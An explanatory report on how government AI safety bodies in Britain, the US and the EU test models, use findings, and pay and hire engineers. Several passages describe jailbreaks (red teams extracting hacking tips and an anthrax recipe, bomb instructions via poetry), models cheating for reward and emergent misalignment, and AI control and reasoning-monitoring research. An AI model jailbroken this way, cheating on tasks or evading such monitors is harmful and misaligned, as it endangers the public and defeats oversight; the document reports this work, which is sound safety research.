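CAISI compared V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar quality and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, it cost between 53 per cent less and 41 per cent more. A buyer who looked only at performance and price might well choose V4 Pro, so the argument for keeping it out of government has to rest mainly on security.

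American agencies can get help with such decisions from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government. In March 2026, CAISI signed an agreement to support USAi, a GSA platform where agencies try out AI tools before adopting them (CAISI, 2026). MeriTalk reports that CAISI's staff help choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing. By June, more than 25 agencies were using USAi, and GSA planned to add another 16 by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*).

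The engineers have to build tests around a department's real work and help it keep measuring the model's performance after the purchase. For example, a department that wants to summarise letters from the public needs to know whether the model misses complaints or invents details, and the model's score on science questions won't help much. The agreement provides methods and advice but does not ban any model.

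Security agencies get the findings through a separate group called TRAINS, which CAISI chairs. Its members include the energy, homeland security and defence departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. They contribute expertise that the centre lacks and can use the results in their own work. Outsiders can read the published assessments, but most of what these agencies do with them is hidden from public view.

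### How Congress used the findings

The clearest public use of the findings was political. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. They had begun investigating in April, and asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, about their use of these models. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, announced the results.

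CAISI wrote in July that GLM-5.2 "probably" had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at the time of its release. In their later foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs wrote that NIST had identified a model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, as the most cyber-capable open-weight model "released to date". If they meant GLM-5.2, they left out "probably" and the limit to the time of the model's release.

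The chairs also cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. That doesn't match CAISI's results, in which GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent. The developer may have tested a newer model or used different tasks, but readers could easily assume that the two findings agree.

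The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, building American open-weight alternatives, and testing Chinese models systematically, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Regular testing would probably mean more work for CAISI. A ban would also require someone to trace where models came from, which is technically difficult because a company can modify a Chinese model, rename it and put it inside another product.

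This policy predates the engineers' tests, which gave politicians more recent evidence for a position many of them already held. MeriTalk reported that in June 2025 Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop federal agencies from using AI from companies such as DeepSeek without special approval. CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation three months later. In September 2026, Congress advanced another bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

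### What Brussels can demand

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models to document how they built and tested them. If a model poses "systemic risk", the company must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

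The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these companies on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 it had proposed simplifying the Act, mainly by delaying rules for high-risk uses of AI, without changing this date. Companies with models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU AI Office, which exercises these powers for the Commission, can take several steps:

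- It can demand a company's technical documents and any further information it needs to check compliance.
- If the documents are not enough, or it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can demand access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
- It can require the company to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

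The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access to a model or breaking the rules on the model itself. UK AISI could not fine Anthropic when the company did not provide Mythos 5.1 before release. But the European duties apply to models that companies place on the EU market, so they don't guarantee the early access that UK AISI negotiates.

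The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy officials, but there is no confirmed count of its engineers. It buys some of the technical work from contractors. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for help with risks such as biological and chemical weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and for software to test agents. The contractors' tasks include modelling how harm might happen and building evaluations.

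The office can also draw on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a "qualified alert", which may lead to an investigation. The Commission can appoint panel members or other independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

The engineers inside the office therefore need to specify tests, supervise contractors and judge other people's evidence, even when they don't run the tests themselves. They also have to prepare for court challenges. Results from ten runs of a model might be enough for a ministerial briefing, but a company facing a large fine would hire statisticians to attack them. The office would need complete records and a defensible account of how it chose the test.

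### Would American testers become regulators?

The Trump administration has preferred agreements with companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The vice-president praised cooperation as an alternative to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

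The accord includes internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Binding audits would need agreed methods, and NIST's guidelines would be an obvious source. An auditor could then fail a company for ignoring practices that NIST wrote as optional advice.

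Some members of Congress want to go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would establish evaluations, allow the government to block dangerous models and create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which also includes NIST. The proposals would change the engineers' work in different ways.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Without a fixed limit to compare the evidence with, engineers might have to argue for blocking a model case by case. This would let them respond quickly to new dangers, but companies would have more reason to complain that they couldn't know the rules in advance.

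Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, developers of advanced models would need approval before release. Companies would have to wait for testing to finish, instead of limiting how long testers have, as they often do now. The regulator would need enough staff to test several models at once, since each week of delay could cost a developer a lot of money. It would also need to decide how much evidence of safety is enough, a question the institutes have so far avoided by refusing to certify models as safe.

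The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could see how a company uses a model before release, a period the UK AISI directors warned is largely hidden from outside testers. But they would also work every day beside the people they check, and might come to share their assumptions or want jobs at the company. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, so an evaluator's notes could become evidence in a lawsuit.

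The same draft would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Engineers would then need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily manipulate, which is harder to develop than a ranking of models on nine benchmarks. They would have some time to work on it, because most of the draft's measures would not begin until mid-2028 even if Congress had passed it at the start of December 2026.

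## How does the work differ from research in companies and universities?

Engineers in government run much the same experiments as engineers in companies, universities and non-profits, often with the same software. The work differs mainly in who wants the answer, how soon they need it, and how much the tester may know and publish. For example, the British institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to a New York Times article that The Star republished in 2026. OpenAI's engineers would want the exact prompts to block them. An official would care more about the six hours, a rough measure of how much the safeguards slow an attacker. A professor might want to know why the method worked and whether it works on other models, and could spend a year finding out.

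### Four kinds of employer

The table compares typical jobs, though individual teams vary a lot. METR, the independent evaluator, is the main example of a non-profit.

| | Government AI safety body | AI company | University | Non-profit such as METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Inform decisions about risk and strengthen safeguards | Make a model safe enough to release | Discover something new | Give the public an outside view of the risks |
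| Main readers | Officials, ministers, developers | Colleagues who train the model, executives | Other researchers | The public, companies, governments |
| Time to deliver | Days or weeks around a release, longer for research | Days or weeks, throughout training | Months or years | Weeks or months |
| Computing power | Ample for testing | The most, but shared with product teams | Usually the least | Donations, plus free use of companies' models |
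| Knowledge of how models are built | Little for closed models | The most | Good for open research models, little for commercial ones | Varies by company, sometimes close to an employee's |
| Freedom to publish | Partial | The company decides | Wide | Wide for its own research, limited for confidential reviews |
| What earns promotion | Work that affects decisions | Better models or safeguards | Papers, grants, teaching | Findings that outsiders trust |

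The British institute published its findings on Claude Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. A university group has no reason to work that fast, because its readers will still want its results next year. Company testers face the same release date as government testers, but they can start on early versions of the model months before outsiders see it.

Researchers' access to computing power depends partly on who funds them. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page offers recruits "ample compute". Companies give METR access to their models and free tokens. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. Each request was about half the American centre's whole annual budget.

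A private non-profit may now know more about how Anthropic trains its models than the British government's testers do. According to The New York Times, the British institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train the leading models. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the non-profit, had begun to get "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

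The employers also reward different habits. The British institute wants people who "track what moves decisions and drop work that doesn't". That is sensible for a body with limited staff, but it could tempt them to drop a slow project that would have mattered in five years, or to make a weak result sound decisive. University researchers have more reason to chase surprising results, which are easier to publish. In a company, a tester who keeps finding problems just before a launch may frustrate all but unusually patient managers.

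### What changes in the engineering

If a model keeps cheating on programming tasks, its developer's engineers can look at what they rewarded during training, change the reward, train another version and see whether the cheating stops. Government engineers usually can't do any of this with a closed model, so they have to look for the cause in a model they can control.

Engineers on the AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team run experiments on open-weight models to reproduce "emergent misalignment", in which a model that learns one bad habit, such as cheating for reward, begins to misbehave in unrelated ways. These experiments can show that a certain kind of training can cause the problem, but not that it did so in a particular company's model. The engineers can also examine the numbers inside a model while it runs, for example with a probe, a small program that learns to recognise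 the internal pattern that accompanies a behaviour such as deception.

Sometimes the engineers have to test a defence that doesn't exist yet. Irving (2026) recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that when the institute began to study AI control, meaning ways to contain a model that might be working against its users, no developer had such protections in place. The researchers therefore built imitation defences and attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since put monitors of this general kind into use. For misuse of biology, companies already have safeguards, so the institute can attack those directly.

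A government institute can compare models from rival companies more easily than the companies can. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor can read this text for signs of bad intentions. The British institute has access to the reasoning of models from several companies, and its engineers are building a benchmark that compares how easy each model is to monitor this way. A company would struggle to do the same because its rivals have little reason to share that text, and customers might not trust a comparison made by one of the competitors.

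Equal terms are surprisingly hard to define, however. The engineers could give every model the same number of tokens, the same amount of money or the same time. On one of the British ranges, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $85 would buy one run of the first or about 71 of the second. Suppose the expensive model succeeded in 60 per cent of runs and the cheap one in only 5 per cent. If the runs were independent, the chance that the cheap model would succeed at least once in 71 attempts is

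1 − 0.95⁷¹ ≈ 0.97.

The expensive model looks far more dangerous when both models get the same number of tokens, but the cheap one does when both get the same amount of money. The equal-money comparison is better for assessing the threat from a criminal with a fixed budget, while the equal-token comparison is better for an attacker who gets only one chance before being detected. Engineers face a similar choice about the test software, or harness. Using one harness for every model is simple and looks fair, but it may favor a model whose developer trained it with similar tools. If the engineers adapt the harness to each model, they have to show that they tried equally hard for all of them.

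Finally, someone has to write the result in terms that an official can use without reading code. The AI Security Institute, for example, stated the gap between open-weight and closed models in months, which an official can plan around more easily than a success rate on 70 tasks.

A simple summary of a test result always leaves out some conditions, and a reasonable rule is to keep any that would change what the official does. If nobody was defending a test network, the summary must include that, because a bank with a good security team might respond differently. The version of the testing software can go in an appendix. An academic paper can include both details because its readers expect to spend more time on it.

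Government engineers also put more work into tools for other people than many researchers do. In June 2026 AISI released an "Engineering Playbook" and parts of the software behind its evaluations. METR has released Hawk, its own system for running evaluations on a large scale, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that at least one government unit uses it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that Inspect could become the standard tool for the whole field. That would make tests from different employers easier to compare, but a fault in Inspect would affect everyone's results.

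### What stays unpublished

Much of the British institute's research goes only to certain government agencies and companies. TIME reported in 2025 that the institute often did not disclose its results or whether a company had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Even favorable results could stay private. For example, the public learned from TIME's unnamed sources that the institute had tested Gemini Ultra before release and found no significant new risks.

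Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. The New York Times described how the red team got a recipe for anthrax from a chatbot by sending it thousands of automated prompts. If the institute published the prompts that worked, others could use them to get the recipe. The newspaper also agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons, which is harder to defend. Naming it could send criminals to the weakest product, but withholding the name prevents customers from avoiding that product and spares its developer embarrassment.

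National security also limits what testers can disclose, because a test may reveal what the government knows about a weapon or which weaknesses in its own defences worry it. Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy as well. Anthropic explains that some of its safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A tester who leaked commercially sensitive information might harm only Anthropic, but would probably lose access to its next model.

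Non-profits accept similar limits to get access to companies' confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out a policy that sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but the colleague best able to spot a mistake may not be allowed to see the work.

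In November 2026 it became clearer that deep access to a company can limit what outside researchers publish. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information before publication. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Earlier that year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from cases noted in the text. The difference may come from the subject as much as from the access, since rivals would want methods for faster research.

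METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts and whether they affected its findings, and to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can't check the missing evidence, but they know that it is missing and that METR and Anthropic interpret it differently. Government AI safety bodies could adopt the same rule without revealing anything dangerous.

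*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a broader reason to publish. Cotra, who writes about the risk of losing control of AI, argues that this science is too young to have settled standards for auditors to apply, because researchers still disagree about how to measure the danger. If the evidence stays private, everyone else has to rely on the judgement of a few experts, and researchers never have the debates that might produce a standard. This matters especially for government testers, whose readers are often officials who can't repeat the test. The case for publishing is much weaker for a recipe for anthrax than for a statistical method, but an institute can publish the method without the recipe.

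Secrecy also makes it harder for staff to show their work to future employers. A virologist who spends two years on tests that nobody outside government may read will have few papers to show a university afterwards. Staff at the British institute can publish and work with outsiders, but their opportunities depend on the subject. Its persuasion researchers could publish in *Science*, while a colleague who tests advice on dangerous viruses might be unable to describe their best work at an interview. Software engineers have more to show, since anyone can read Inspect's code.

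### Why people joined

Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the British institute in April 2024, makes the fullest case for a government job in *Why I joined AISI*. He gives two main reasons. First, he thought that progress on safety was too slow to keep up with AI, since every existing method had important problems to solve before anyone could rely on it. Second, he thought that if more time was needed, companies and governments would have to agree on safer choices, which competition made difficult for companies to do alone. Governments could help companies coordinate, but only if those governments understood the risks.

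Irving's second reason was a shortage of people. He wrote that all kinds of safety work lacked staff, but that "technical work adjacent to policy is even more understaffed", especially at senior level. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. His argument was about where one more person would make the most difference, and he did not want every safety researcher to follow him. The argument should therefore weaken as government teams grow. The British institute now has more than 100 technical staff, though companies have also been hiring.

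Irving also had a more personal reason for moving to government. Safety research inside a company can make its models more useful and so speed up the race that worries the researcher. He thought the benefits often outweighed this risk, but found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day" and described the move as a relief.

When he announced in 2026 that he was leaving for family reasons, he wrote that his reasons for joining still held. At first, he spent about 80 per cent of his technical advising on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, about 80 per cent went to advising teams across the institute. A senior researcher who wants to spend all day on one problem might not enjoy that.

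As evidence that the work affects policy, Irving says he helped in his first few days with the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. He also cites the attention several governments gave the institute's results on Mythos. He adds that much of the rest happened in private, so outsiders have to take his word for it.

Joseph Bloom, who leads the Model Transparency team, argues in *Joseph Bloom's Shortform* that the job is useful whether or not politicians become willing to act. If they do, they will need people who know which rules make sense. Otherwise, the institute can still show companies where their safeguards fail and make safer choices easier for them. He also likes the incentives, because staff can't have significant conflicts of interest. Many senior people could work at a frontier company but have chosen not to, so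 they have little need to impress one, though Bloom admits that junior staff may be keener to.

Bloom thinks the pressures to overstate and understate risks roughly cancel out. That may be true on average, but individual reports could still overstate or understate them. His team protects against this better by writing down what it expects before an experiment and keeping observations separate from conclusions. Bloom was recruiting when he wrote this, and Irving's first essay also ended with an invitation to apply, so neither was trying to list the job's faults.

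Others give simpler reasons. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard. He likes seeing developers fix the weaknesses he finds. "They actually strengthen their system with us," he told The New York Times. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. He called the decision expensive but right, because he believes "the government has a role to play".

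### The case for working elsewhere

A company is the obvious place for someone who wants to change a model directly. A government tester can report that a model deceives its users, but the developer's engineers decide how to respond and can try ten fixes in a week. Irving accepts that some research is easiest inside a company, such as work that needs the largest training runs or full access to the internals of the newest models.

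In 2024 Akash argued in *Akash's Shortform* that company employees who were unsure of making much difference should probably move to government work. One reply warned of "evaporative cooling", in which the people who care most about safety leave, those who remain care less on average, and the company's decisions may get worse. One departure from a large safety team might hardly matter, but the last person willing to object to a launch could do more good by staying than by moving to government.

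Universities suit people who want to choose their own questions and publish the answers. Academics can get some useful results without privileged access to models. For example, academics in Italy got an AI model to give bomb-making instructions by putting the request into poetry. A professor can also spend years on a theory that no customer has asked for, and can teach students whom companies and government institutes will later hire. But academics often get a new model only when the public does, and if they sign an agreement to see it earlier, they may have to accept the same secrecy as others with early access.

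Non-profits can criticise governments as well as companies, which a civil servant can seldom do in public. But they may depend on the companies they assess. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its office is in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not audit a client, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

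The point about ties is strong, and civil-service rules on conflicts of interest give government testers an advantage here. The point about authority also applies to the British institute, which has no right to see a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that in autumn 2026 the institute took 17 days to regain access after the White House intervened. Friendly relations with governments could also make a non-profit such as METR more cautious, since it works with the British institute and gives technical help to the EU AI Office.

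### Facts and personal fit

This disagreement is partly about facts, such as how much of the most important safety research requires a company's access. When Irving left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside a company. Two years later he called this "a bad take" because, he wrote, company teams tend to pursue a narrow set of ideas and leave many others to outsiders. The work on AI control is some evidence for his newer view, since the institute was studying such defences before developers used them. But someone who thinks that safety depends mainly on how companies train their largest models could accept that example and still prefer to work at a company.

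People also disagree about how much one more researcher would add in each place. Irving has since argued that company safety teams have reached diminishing returns, and that other governments often listen more readily to a government than to a non-profit with the same evidence. Both claims are plausible but hard to measure. It is also hard to predict one person's impact from the average value of a team. An engineer who can redesign a company's training process may be irreplaceable there, while one whose colleagues could easily take over the work might do more good in a ministry.

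Researchers who agree on all the facts above could still choose different jobs, because the choice also depends on personal preference. One may want a public list of papers, while another would rather explain a result to a minister. Some people can't bear to leave a fault for another organisation to fix, and others would be miserable working for a company whose main product worries them. Where a person's family lives also matters. Irving called the institute his favourite job so far, then left to move back to California and start a non-profit.

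## How do civil-service pay and hiring rules shape the technical teams?

Civil-service pay scales suit machine-learning engineers badly, because a good engineer can earn more at an AI company than the officials who run the ministry. The scales are better suited to people who join early, rise a grade every few years and stay for the pension. Hiring under the ordinary rules can also take so long that the best candidates accept another job first. UK AISI and CAISI have both had to work around the pay and hiring rules, which helps explain why many of their technical jobs last only a few years.

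### How UK AISI tops up its salaries

Technical staff at UK AISI receive a base salary on the civil-service scale for their grade, plus a "technical talent allowance" that brings their total pay closer to what a specialist could earn elsewhere. The institute tells applicants that the allowance is paid with the rest of their salary and that they can spend it as they like.

In 2025 the AI Security Institute advertised for research engineers to help get the best performance out of models in tests. At Level 6, the second-highest level, it offered a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £56,230 to £66,230:

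£68,770 + £56,230 = £125,000

£68,770 + £66,230 = £135,000

Level 7 had the same base but an allowance of £76,230, more than half of the £145,000 total. The institute could pay this much because it placed the job outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff, on the grounds that the work needed deep expertise in frontier AI.

*Misuse Red Team*, an AI Security Institute job notice for researchers and engineers that closed at the end of September 2026, lists the same totals as a year earlier but splits them differently between base pay and allowance. The last column of the table shows the institute's contribution to an employee's pension, which is 28.97 per cent of the 2026 base.

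| Level | Base, 2025 | Base, 2026 | Allowance, 2026 | Total, both years | Employer's pension contribution, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
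| 7 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

Base salaries rose by 8 to 12 per cent, depending on the level, but the allowance fell by the same cash amount. New recruits in 2026 therefore got the same total pay as those in 2025, although prices had risen. They gained a little on their pensions. At Level 6, the extra £5,835 of base salary adds about £1,690 a year in employer contributions.

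The institute pays pension contributions on base salary but not on the allowance. If it paid 28.97 per cent on the whole £145,000, the contribution at Level 7 would be about £42,000 instead of £21,600. The difference of £20,400 a year should matter more to someone considering staying for twenty years than to someone staying for two. Promotion from Level 6 to Level 7 doesn't increase the contribution, because both levels have the same base salary.

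The institute has paid its staff this way from the start. According to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*, its first adverts, in late 2023, offered between £85,000 and £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. One post, leading the analysis of safeguards, had a base salary of £54,710 and an allowance of up to £80,290. The top of the advertised range has since risen by only £10,000.

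These are high salaries for the British government. Dunton reports in *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* that in 2026 the institute's parent department offered £174,000 for a director general, one of its most senior officials. A Level 7 engineer earns 83 per cent of that, perhaps without managing anyone. The department said it did not need the director general to be "the most technical person in the room", so it was willing to pay nearly as much for technical skill as for directing technical work.

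### What AI companies pay

The same £145,000 looks small compared with pay at the AI companies. It was worth about $195,000 in May 2026, when a New York Times article in The Star reported that many of the institute's staff had turned down or left packages worth several million dollars. An engineer who gave up $2 million a year for this salary would take a pay cut of about 90%. The article did not identify these people or describe their contracts, and packages that large probably include shares, so the figure is a rough guide to what the best-paid recruits gave up, but not to what a typical software engineer would give up.

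Shares are the part of company pay that a ministry can't match. The same article puts Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and possibly $900 billion in 2026, a 225-fold increase. An employee who held $100,000 of shares at the first valuation could have had up to $22.5 million at the second, though sales of new shares would have reduced this. Nobody could have counted on that gain in 2023, but candidates comparing job offers now know it happened, and no Treasury allowance could make up for missing a similar one.

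UK AISI therefore can't compete on pay, so its recruits need other reasons to join. The allowance probably matters most to people who already want the job and have to pay London rents. Without it, a young engineer at Level 3 would earn only the base salary of £39,850, and many people who could have accepted £70,000 couldn't afford to take the job.

### Fair and open competition

British law normally requires the civil service to appoint people on merit, through fair and open competition. A department advertises the job, judges every applicant by the same criteria and appoints the best. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces the rule and can allow exceptions. Its *Exceptions* lists ten kinds, including temporary appointments, secondments from other employers and appointments of people with highly specialist skills.

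In 2024, UK AISI told the Civil Service Commission that it could not recruit fast enough under the ordinary rule. The specialists it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The institute also argued that it had to set up its team quickly and could not find the skills elsewhere in government.

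High pay made the problem worse. Departments can make many temporary appointments of up to two years on their own authority. But they need the Commission's advance approval for each exceptional appointment at Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service (director level), or at any lower grade where the salary reaches the minimum for that band. The technical talent allowance can raise an engineer's pay to that minimum even if the engineer manages no staff. The institute could then need the Commission's approval to hire one programmer, because of a rule intended to control the appointment of senior officials.

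The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which let a department agree conditions with the Commission in advance and then appoint people without seeking approval for each one. For UK AISI, the conditions covered the type of job and the selection method, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported regularly on whom it hired. As the Commission became more confident in the process, it raised the number of people the department could appoint this way, and it has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

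The Commission also publishes the names of people who join at or above the pay threshold, unless a name needs to be kept confidential. *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (Civil Service Commission, 2025) names 15 people recruited to the institute from April to September 2025. All 15 had 24-month temporary appointments. They included the heads of testing and alignment, but also people whose job title was simply "Research Engineer" or "Software Engineer". The list names only 33 people across government, and the other 18 were secondees, mostly lawyers at the competition regulator. UK AISI probably hired more than 15 people by exception in those six months, because the list leaves out confidential names and everyone below the threshold.

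The Commission regards the pilot as a success. Its chief executive, Kate Owen, said it had helped the institute "not by lowering standards" but by applying the principles flexibly, and Jade Leung said it let the institute compete for people in demand worldwide. Neither is a neutral judge, since Owen approved the arrangement and Leung benefited from it. The Commission did not report how many days the pilot saved or how the new recruits performed compared with those hired through open competition. Applicants to the red team can still face six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders, and few are likely to finish within a week.

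### Why keep the ordinary rule?

Open competition makes it harder for ministers and officials to give public jobs to their friends, and it gives a chance to people the recruiters have never met. The Civil Service Commission argues that the public needs assurance that civil servants got their jobs on merit, which is hard to give if departments can skip the competition whenever they are in a hurry.

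Departments made 6,977 exceptions in 2023–24, about 7 per cent of all civil-service appointments, according to Civil Service World's *Appointments row*. Exceptions led to a political dispute after the general election of July 2024, and the Commission reviewed all those that departments had made on their own authority that July and August. The dispute included the institute's recruits. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in its *Response* to a request for its figures that many of its recent exceptions were technical staff for the institute, with skills the civil service did not have.

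The review found fewer exceptions than usual for a period of that length. The Commission was largely satisfied with how departments had approved them, but told every department to justify each exception clearly, challenge requests properly and keep track of the people it had appointed. When the Commission checked in December 2025, only about half of the organisations had fully done so.

The requirement to advertise jobs publicly is particularly useful in a field as small as AI safety, where many of the candidates have worked together or studied under the same people. An institute that hires through its own contacts can easily end up with staff who agree about which risks matter. It can use technical interviews to check that a candidate is good enough, but not to find out whether a better one would have applied if the job had been advertised. UK AISI reduces the danger of hiring like-minded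 staff by advertising many of its jobs publicly, and it would be sensible to keep doing so even where an exception means it doesn't have to.

However, some standard hiring methods seem to work badly for specialists. Peter Wallich, a former adviser on AI risk at the institute, argues in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels can miss people with rare technical skills. Name-blind recruitment hides applicants' identities to prevent bias, but the best evidence about a researcher may be a well-known paper or piece of software with the researcher's name on it. A standard panel might reward a fluent answer about teamwork but have nobody who can tell whether the applicant's experiment made sense. Better panels would solve much of this without any exception to open competition.

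### Direct hire in the United States

American agencies normally have to rank the candidates for a job and give preference to military veterans. For its technical staff, CAISI uses direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip both steps in occupations where it has a severe shortage of candidates. The agency then sends everyone who meets the minimum requirements to the hiring official. Federal employees who have lost their jobs still get priority if they score at least 85 on the agency's assessment.

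CAISI limited résumés to two pages and warned that nobody would read a third. Academics often list every publication, so many of them would have to cut a great deal. Applicants could also answer four optional, unscored questions in writing. Those who did had to certify that they had written the answers without help from a consultant or an AI model. UK AISI's rule is less strict. It lets applicants use AI as long as what they submit is true and comes from their own experience.

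CAISI could extend the appointment to as long as four years without another competition, twice the length of the British appointments on the Commission's list. But the American recruit may first have to serve a one-year trial. The job then ends automatically unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". The agency can consider its own needs as well as the recruit's performance, so an engineer who did excellent work could still lose the job if priorities changed. Someone deciding whether to leave a secure job in California would have good reason to count on only one year.

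The case for the ordinary American rule is much like the case for the British one. Ranking candidates forces an agency to explain why it preferred one to another, and veterans' preference rewards military service. An agency that declares a shortage of candidates can set both aside, even though a well-known AI centre may attract plenty of qualified applicants. But CAISI had a plausible case for a shortage, because people who can test frontier models can usually earn more building them.

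### The $197,200 ceiling

NIST has more freedom over pay than most federal agencies. It groups jobs into five broad bands instead of the usual 15 grades and links pay raises to performance. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), a job notice from February, covered the top two bands and offered $121,785 to $197,200.

The American maximum is almost the same as UK AISI's, which was worth about $195,000, so neither government pays its best engineers much more than $200,000. The American minimum is much higher than the British minimum of £65,000 (about $87,000 at the same exchange rate), partly because the British scale includes junior staff.

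The American ceiling causes most trouble in San Francisco, where CAISSI also hires. Federal employees get a percentage on top of their base pay to reflect local wages. NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026) puts this at 46.34 per cent in San Francisco, and NIST uses 33.94 per cent in Washington. The ceiling of $197,200 is the same in both cities. An engineer in Washington with a base of $147,230 just reaches it:

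$147,230 × 1.3394 ≈ $197,200

In San Francisco, the same engineer should get

$147,230 × 1.4634 ≈ $215,460.

The ceiling takes away about $18,000 of that, so the most experienced staff lose part of the adjustment for high local wages in the city where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. UK AISI could in principle raise its allowance if it began to lose too many people, but CAISSI can't pay above the ceiling unless the rules change.

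### The cuts of 2025

NIST lost staff in 2025 during the Trump administration's wider cuts to the federal workforce, though it is unclear how many of them worked on AI. Across the government, the early dismissals fell mainly on recent recruits, who have the weakest job protection. NIST's AI centre had existed only since November 2023, so nearly all its staff were recent recruits, which made the team vulnerable even if nobody intended to close it.

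The cuts also affected recruitment. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, concluded in November 2025 that the government was unlikely to hire many permanent AI specialists in the foreseeable future because it was trying to shrink its workforce. It described the government's existing AI teams, including CAISI, as small and overstretched. A high salary alone might not persuade engineers who had watched the dismissals to join.

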